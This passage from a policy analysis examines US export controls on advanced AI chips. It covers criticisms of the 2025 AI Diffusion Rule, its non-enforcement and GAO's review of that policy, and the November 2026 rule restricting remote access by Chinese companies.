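| Typical 2027 chip (estimate) | 6,400 | 220 | 41,000 |

The falling chip counts overstate the loss, because by this measure 13,200 GB300s do as much work as 50,000 H100s. A bank with a fixed workload would lose nothing, but a country trying to keep up with the most advanced developers would fall steadily behind. That was partly deliberate, but the country cap did not rise over time, as the national VEU allowance did.

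### Would buyers have turned to China?

Nearly all the industry critics argued that the rule would push countries toward Chinese suppliers. In SIIA's *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024), five trade groups predicted that second-tier countries would turn to "Chinese state-linked companies eager to fill the void". Jason Oxman, the head of ITI, warned that a lost American advantage would be "difficult, if not impossible, to regain", Fox News reported. Daniel Castro of ITIF (2025) wrote that countries might side with whichever power offered uninterrupted access, and that only the United States was threatening to cut them off. Smith compared the danger to China's rise in 5G telecommunications.

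China had few chips to offer in early 2025. CSIS cited a SemiAnalysis projection that China would make 1.8 million of Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips by the end of the year, while American companies would install 14.3 million much better chips in the United States alone. The 910B had between an eighth and a fifth of the computing power of Nvidia's best chip. According to Anthropic, the newer 910C did about half as much work per watt as Nvidia's GB200.

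Almost nobody outside China was using Chinese AI chips. Goodrich said that no one had found a data center abroad with the equivalent of 10,000 to 20,000 H100s running entirely on them. Heim found only two AI models trained on Huawei's Ascend chips among roughly 260 whose hardware was known. A buyer would also have to rewrite its software, since most developers work with Nvidia's CUDA, and Goodrich doubted that a cloud company in Thailand would have the skills to move to Huawei's equivalent. 5G is a poor comparison because Huawei could supply competitive equipment in large volumes there.

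Buyers also had an easier way around the cap than buying from Huawei. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) explains that weaker chips, such as Nvidia's H20, did not count toward the cap. Goodrich expected buyers who wanted to avoid licenses to choose the H20, which is good at running models that someone else has trained.

China could still have exported enough chips to supply one country for show. Matching a full country cap would have taken about 63,000 of the 910C chips, only a few percent of projected output. Goodrich thought Beijing might do this on a small scale to make the American rule look like a failure, using H20s to fill the gap at home. That would have embarrassed Washington, but supplying the whole second tier would have taken far more chips, and Chinese customers were already waiting for theirs.

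The rule's long-term effects are harder to judge. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) argued that limits on about 150 countries would push them toward computing systems not based on American technology. CSIS thought some of these countries might jointly develop cheaper, mid-range chips to avoid depending on either power. Heim, who supported the rule, said the most likely way for it to fail was for officials to assume that "because it's fine now, it will be fine in the future".

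By February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026) described the American lead as narrowing and China as moving to compete for AI markets abroad. The caps can't have caused this, since nobody enforced them, but defenders of the rule could not have relied on the supply figures of early 2025 forever. The prediction of a quick Chinese takeover fails. We can't know whether the caps would have sped up a slow one, because they were never tested.

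Castro also argued that American developers of closed models would face controls that foreign rivals could avoid by using open models. The exemption for closed models weaker than the best open one partly answers this objection, because an American company would have faced the controls only while it was ahead of its open competitors.

### Complexity

Glueck mocked the rule's acronyms, counting eight, but his more serious complaint was that VEUs had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's security standard for its most sensitive unclassified data in the cloud. He wrote that most commercial data centers, even in the United States, don't meet it and have no reason to. Microsoft disagreed with Oracle on this point. Smith wanted to remove the quantitative caps but keep the security standards, which he called "what matters most".

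Smaller companies would have found the process harder. CSIS counted 19 requirements for universal status. Applicants for national status needed approval from four government departments, and a data center built with borrowed money could run into financial trouble while its owner waited. But Goodrich questioned whether a Nepalese cloud supplier that couldn't get through the process should have been building an AI data center at all.

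In December 2024, the five trade groups also worried that sellers would have to add up worldwide sales, including their competitors', to know whether a country had reached its cap. In the final rule, BIS took on that count itself, which spared the companies but gave more work to an agency that the groups also considered too small for the job. Anthropic, Microsoft and TechNet's *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) all asked for more resources for BIS, although they disagreed about the rule itself.

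Heim thought the switch to single approvals might reduce the total number of licenses, which is plausible at least for the Gulf. The Carnegie Endowment said the obvious alternative, a separate deal with each country, would require dozens of negotiations and thousands of licensing decisions. But the complaint about complexity still holds. Even Senators Warren and Rounds, who favored export controls on AI chips, wrote that critics had "rightfully" found the rule overly complicated.

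### Process

Six trade groups wrote to President Biden on the day the rule came out and copied Estevez. In NFTC's *Export Controls Rulemaking* (2025), they called the hurried publication "an unprecedented abandonment of time-honored regulatory norms", because BIS had neither published a proposal nor consulted industry. John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, also complained in its *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025) that BIS had rushed out the rule "without any meaningful input from industry".

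BIS acted within the law, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and take comments first. Finkle's phrase "legislative review" is also irrelevant, since agencies write regulations under powers that Congress has already given them. And the drafting was not very secret. Reuters had published details in December, Glueck (2024) had attacked the draft that month in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*, and Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had all lobbied against it.

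But lobbying against a leaked draft is a poor substitute for a public comment period. Glueck, for example, devoted part of his posts to provisions that BIS then changed, such as the number of favored allies and a 60-day deadline. A published proposal might also have revealed the problems with Poland and the 7% limit while BIS could still fix them quietly. The complaint is a valid criticism of how BIS made the rule, but it has little bearing on whether the rule was good.

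By mid-May 2025 the docket of the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) held 67 comments, not many for a rule covering most of the world. Anthropic and CNAS both submitted comments on 29 April, CNAS's under the title *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025). Both suggested changes to the rule but warned against pausing it to make them. Anthropic said that Chinese firms were already stockpiling chips ahead of the 15 May compliance date, and CNAS said that even a short pause could "open the floodgates".

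## From non-enforcement in May 2025 to repeal in November 2026

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. According to the research firm Kharon, BIS said the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and undermined relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". Nvidia and Microsoft had been making much the same complaints since January.

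BIS also promised a replacement. Jeffrey Kessler, who now held Estevez's old job, spoke of a "bold, inclusive strategy" to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries" while keeping it from adversaries, according to *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block. Those words could also describe the Biden administration's rule. Estevez had said the new administration would have 120 days to make adjustments. After 118 days, it announced that it would repeal the rule, two days before the public comment period ended.

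An agency repeals a regulation by issuing another regulation, and BIS had issued only a press release. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found two versions of the release. BIS "initiated" a rescission in a PDF dated 12 May and "announced" one on a web page dated 13 May, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The Commerce Department told GAO that it had only begun the process and that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official compilation of federal rules. Sellers could in practice ignore the country caps from May 2025, though the caps legally stayed in force for another 18 months.

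### The withdrawn replacement

Despite the press release, BIS wrote in its spring 2025 regulatory agenda that it intended to rescind only "portions" of the rule and issue "a more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI technology securely abroad. On 26 February 2026, a draft reached the White House office that reviews regulations, according to *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026), a post on the blog Chemical Facility Security News. BIS withdrew the draft on 13 March, according to the blog's *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

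By then BIS had loosened its controls on China. On 15 January 2026 it stopped presuming denial for some applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, to China and began reviewing them case by case. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists conditions including testing in the United States and safeguards on remote access. On paper, BIS would refuse a Polish buyer once Poland reached its cap, even though a Chinese buyer of H200s could get an individual review.

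### Was non-enforcement itself a rule?

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO in November 2025 whether BIS should have sent its announcement to Congress. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, an agency must submit each new rule to both houses and to the head of GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress can then use special procedures to disapprove it. The act defines a rule broadly, so a policy statement can count as one even if the agency never calls it a rule.

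GAO answered on 12 May 2026 that the planned rescission was not yet final, because BIS had taken none of the steps needed to repeal the regulation. But it found that the non-enforcement policy was final and that BIS had to submit it to Congress, because BIS had given its staff a definite instruction that applied to every company, without presenting it as a draft or asking for comments.

The Commerce Department had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. It cited a court test for when an agency's action is final, but GAO replied that this test determines when someone can sue, not when Congress gets to review a rule. The department also cited earlier cases where GAO let agencies change their enforcement priorities without going to Congress.

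GAO had excused some similar policies. In 2024 it decided that the Education Department did not have to submit a 12-month policy of sparing student-loan borrowers the usual penalties for missed payments. GAO said the cases differed because those borrowers still owed the money and interest kept accruing, whereas BIS had in effect suspended the AI Diffusion Rule's licensing and reporting duties altogether. This distinction is somewhat weak, since those duties also remained in the regulations. The more convincing difference is that the student-loan policy had an end date and BIS's did not. The Commerce Department also weakened its case by telling GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which is hard to reconcile with calling it an internal matter.

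GAO's decision had little immediate effect. It couldn't make BIS enforce the rule, and a resolution of disapproval would have needed President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. BIS still wasn't enforcing the rule in mid-2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury wrote that companies had to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance. A seller shipping a large order to Poland without a license was relying on a policy that, in GAO's view, could not lawfully take effect yet. The seller's risk was small under an administration that disliked the rule, but it might have been greater under a later one.

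### Chinese-owned companies outside China

Non-enforcement also made it unclear whether an older control still applied. Since November 2023, sellers had needed a license to ship advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company was. The AI Diffusion Rule put its worldwide license requirement in the same paragraph of the regulations as that control. Once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, an exporter could reasonably wonder whether it still needed a license to supply a company in Kuala Lumpur with a parent in Shenzhen.

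The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) answered in guidance dated 31 May 2026 that the license requirement for Chinese-owned companies predated the AI Diffusion Rule, so the non-enforcement policy did not lift it and exporters should "continue to seek BIS licenses". Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) describes the guidance as closing an ambiguity that the rollback had created.

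Trump officials disputed whether the gap had ever existed, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). The same article described an 18-month gap in which Chinese firms may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses, although less than 13 months passed between the announcement and the guidance.

BIS probably had the better legal argument. The 2023 requirement came first, and Kharon had observed in May 2025 that BIS seemed to be narrowing its focus to China's access. But Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reports that BIS also told legitimate data center operators that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require them to stop using or servicing their chips. BIS probably would not have needed to reassure them if everyone had already understood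 the policy.

### Estevez looks back

In his June 2026 interview with The Wire China, Estevez corrected the interviewer's assumption that the administration had scrapped the rule. He said officials had only promised not to enforce it and that it was "still on the books", as it was until November. He was not "a big fan" of some of its factors but thought it "laid out a good methodology". He said its main purpose was not to reduce the number of chips that countries received. A vetted company in a country with an American agreement could get more than "anyone really would need" in a short time if it met conditions on cybersecurity, physical access and remote use, which he considered "still good policy".

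This fairly describes how the rule treated vetted companies, but it leaves out unvetted buyers. The country caps limited how many chips those buyers could have, and Estevez still gave no reason for the size of the caps.

Estevez also ranked the dangers more clearly than he had in January 2025. He doubted that smuggling ("a little drip here, a little drip there") could supply as many chips as China needed, and considered remote access the greater risk. In the Middle East, he had worried more about Chinese companies using the chips over a network than about diversion. He did not object to the Trump administration's chip deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia if they included rules on security and remote access. But he would not have allowed H200 sales to China, because the chip was "multiples better than the line that we had drawn".

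His ranking fits poorly with the rule he had defended, which would have done more to limit smuggling than to limit chip rentals to ordinary Chinese companies.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS released a new interim final rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. In Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release, BIS said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. That is an odd thing for the agency in charge of export controls to announce. ("Super intelligence" here just means AI. An executive order had changed the official term.)

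Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reported for the Associated Press that the release came on the day President Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Chinese leader Xi Jinping. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, amid a controversy over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the controversy. The controversy may explain the rule's timing better than its contents, since lawyers had been expecting a rule on remote access for some time.

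Before the interim final rule on remote access, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad even if shipping those chips to it required a license. BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule therefore applies to the chips themselves. A seller needs a license if it knows that the chips will go into a data center that supplies more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. BIS reviews applications case by case.

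Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s, or 200 of Nvidia's newer GB300s. A data center with 760 H100s draws roughly one megawatt, and CSIS had expected ByteDance alone to lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia by 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), BIS counts linked data centers together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among them. The control also covers data centers that start serving Chinese companies after receiving their chips. Data centers already serving such companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

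BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers or social media users see, because it considers them less dangerous. ByteDance could presumably keep using rented chips to pick videos for TikTok. But the same chips can also train a language model, and checking what a customer runs is much harder than checking how many chips it rents.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the rule, calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". That is reasonable as policy, since renting a thousand chips is nearly as useful to an AI developer as owning them, but it fits the history less neatly. Morrison Foerster considered some of what BIS wrote about the legality of earlier data center deployments contestable, and the 2009 opinion gives companies grounds to contest it.

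BIS also began requiring a license to send advanced chips to five countries that it said presented "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion": Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting other officials. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller files reports. BIS threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter controls.

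Chip factories and packaging companies already had to presume that certain advanced chips were controlled data center chips unless they could show otherwise. BIS gave chip designers in some countries fewer ways to overcome this presumption, to make it harder for them to have advanced chips made abroad without American oversight.

### What BIS removed and what it kept

BIS removed the worldwide license requirement, the country caps and the control on model weights. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, also lists among the removed provisions the exemptions for allied countries and small orders, and the validated end user (VEU) provisions for data centers.

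Morrison Foerster identified two important parts of the rule that survived, although Gayed wrote that BIS had rescinded all of it. One is a license exception for manufacturing, which lets companies move advanced chips between countries for purposes such as production and storage. The other applies American controls worldwide to chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Without it, the new limits on remote access would miss many of the chips they are meant to cover, since Nvidia relies heavily on factories in Taiwan.

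| Subject | January 2025 rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Countries needing a license | All, with exemptions | Arms-embargoed countries, others under earlier controls such as the Gulf states, and five new ones |
| Country caps | About 50,000 H100s through 2027 in the second tier | None |
| Small orders | Up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a license | No general exemption |
| American cloud companies | At least 50% of computing power at home, no more than 7% in any one second-tier country | No such limits; sellers report shipments to the five countries |
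| Allied cloud companies | Could get the same single approval as American ones | Need a license in the five countries |
| Renting chips to Chinese companies | Largely allowed in approved data centers | License above 12 million TPP, except for recommender systems |
| Closed model weights | License above 10^26 operations | No such control |

The new rule is far looser for most second-tier countries. A Polish company that wants 60,000 H100s needs neither a license nor VEU status, and India no longer has a cap. Oracle could go ahead with its planned investment in Malaysia without exceeding a 7% limit, though it would still need to watch how much computing power it sold to Chinese customers.

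Small buyers in the five countries are worse off than they would have been under the 2025 rule. A Malaysian bank ordering 500 H100s, the kind of buyer Estevez had reassured in January 2025, now apparently needs a license because the small-order exemption is gone. A Japanese cloud company building in Singapore also apparently needs one, while an American competitor there does not. The 2025 rule would have let companies from Japan and 17 other allies compete on nearly equal terms.

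BIS thus acted on the danger Estevez considered greater, but dropped the general security standards he still thought were good policy. It can still attach security conditions to individual licenses, but this will mean more case-by-case work. The agency has lost many experienced staff, according to Estevez in The Wire China.

In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar welcomed the rule as "an important step." Some in Congress wanted to go further. The House had already passed Representative Michael Lawler's bill to extend export controls to remote access by statute, and senators were considering a proposal to let Congress review licenses for chip sales to China. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.
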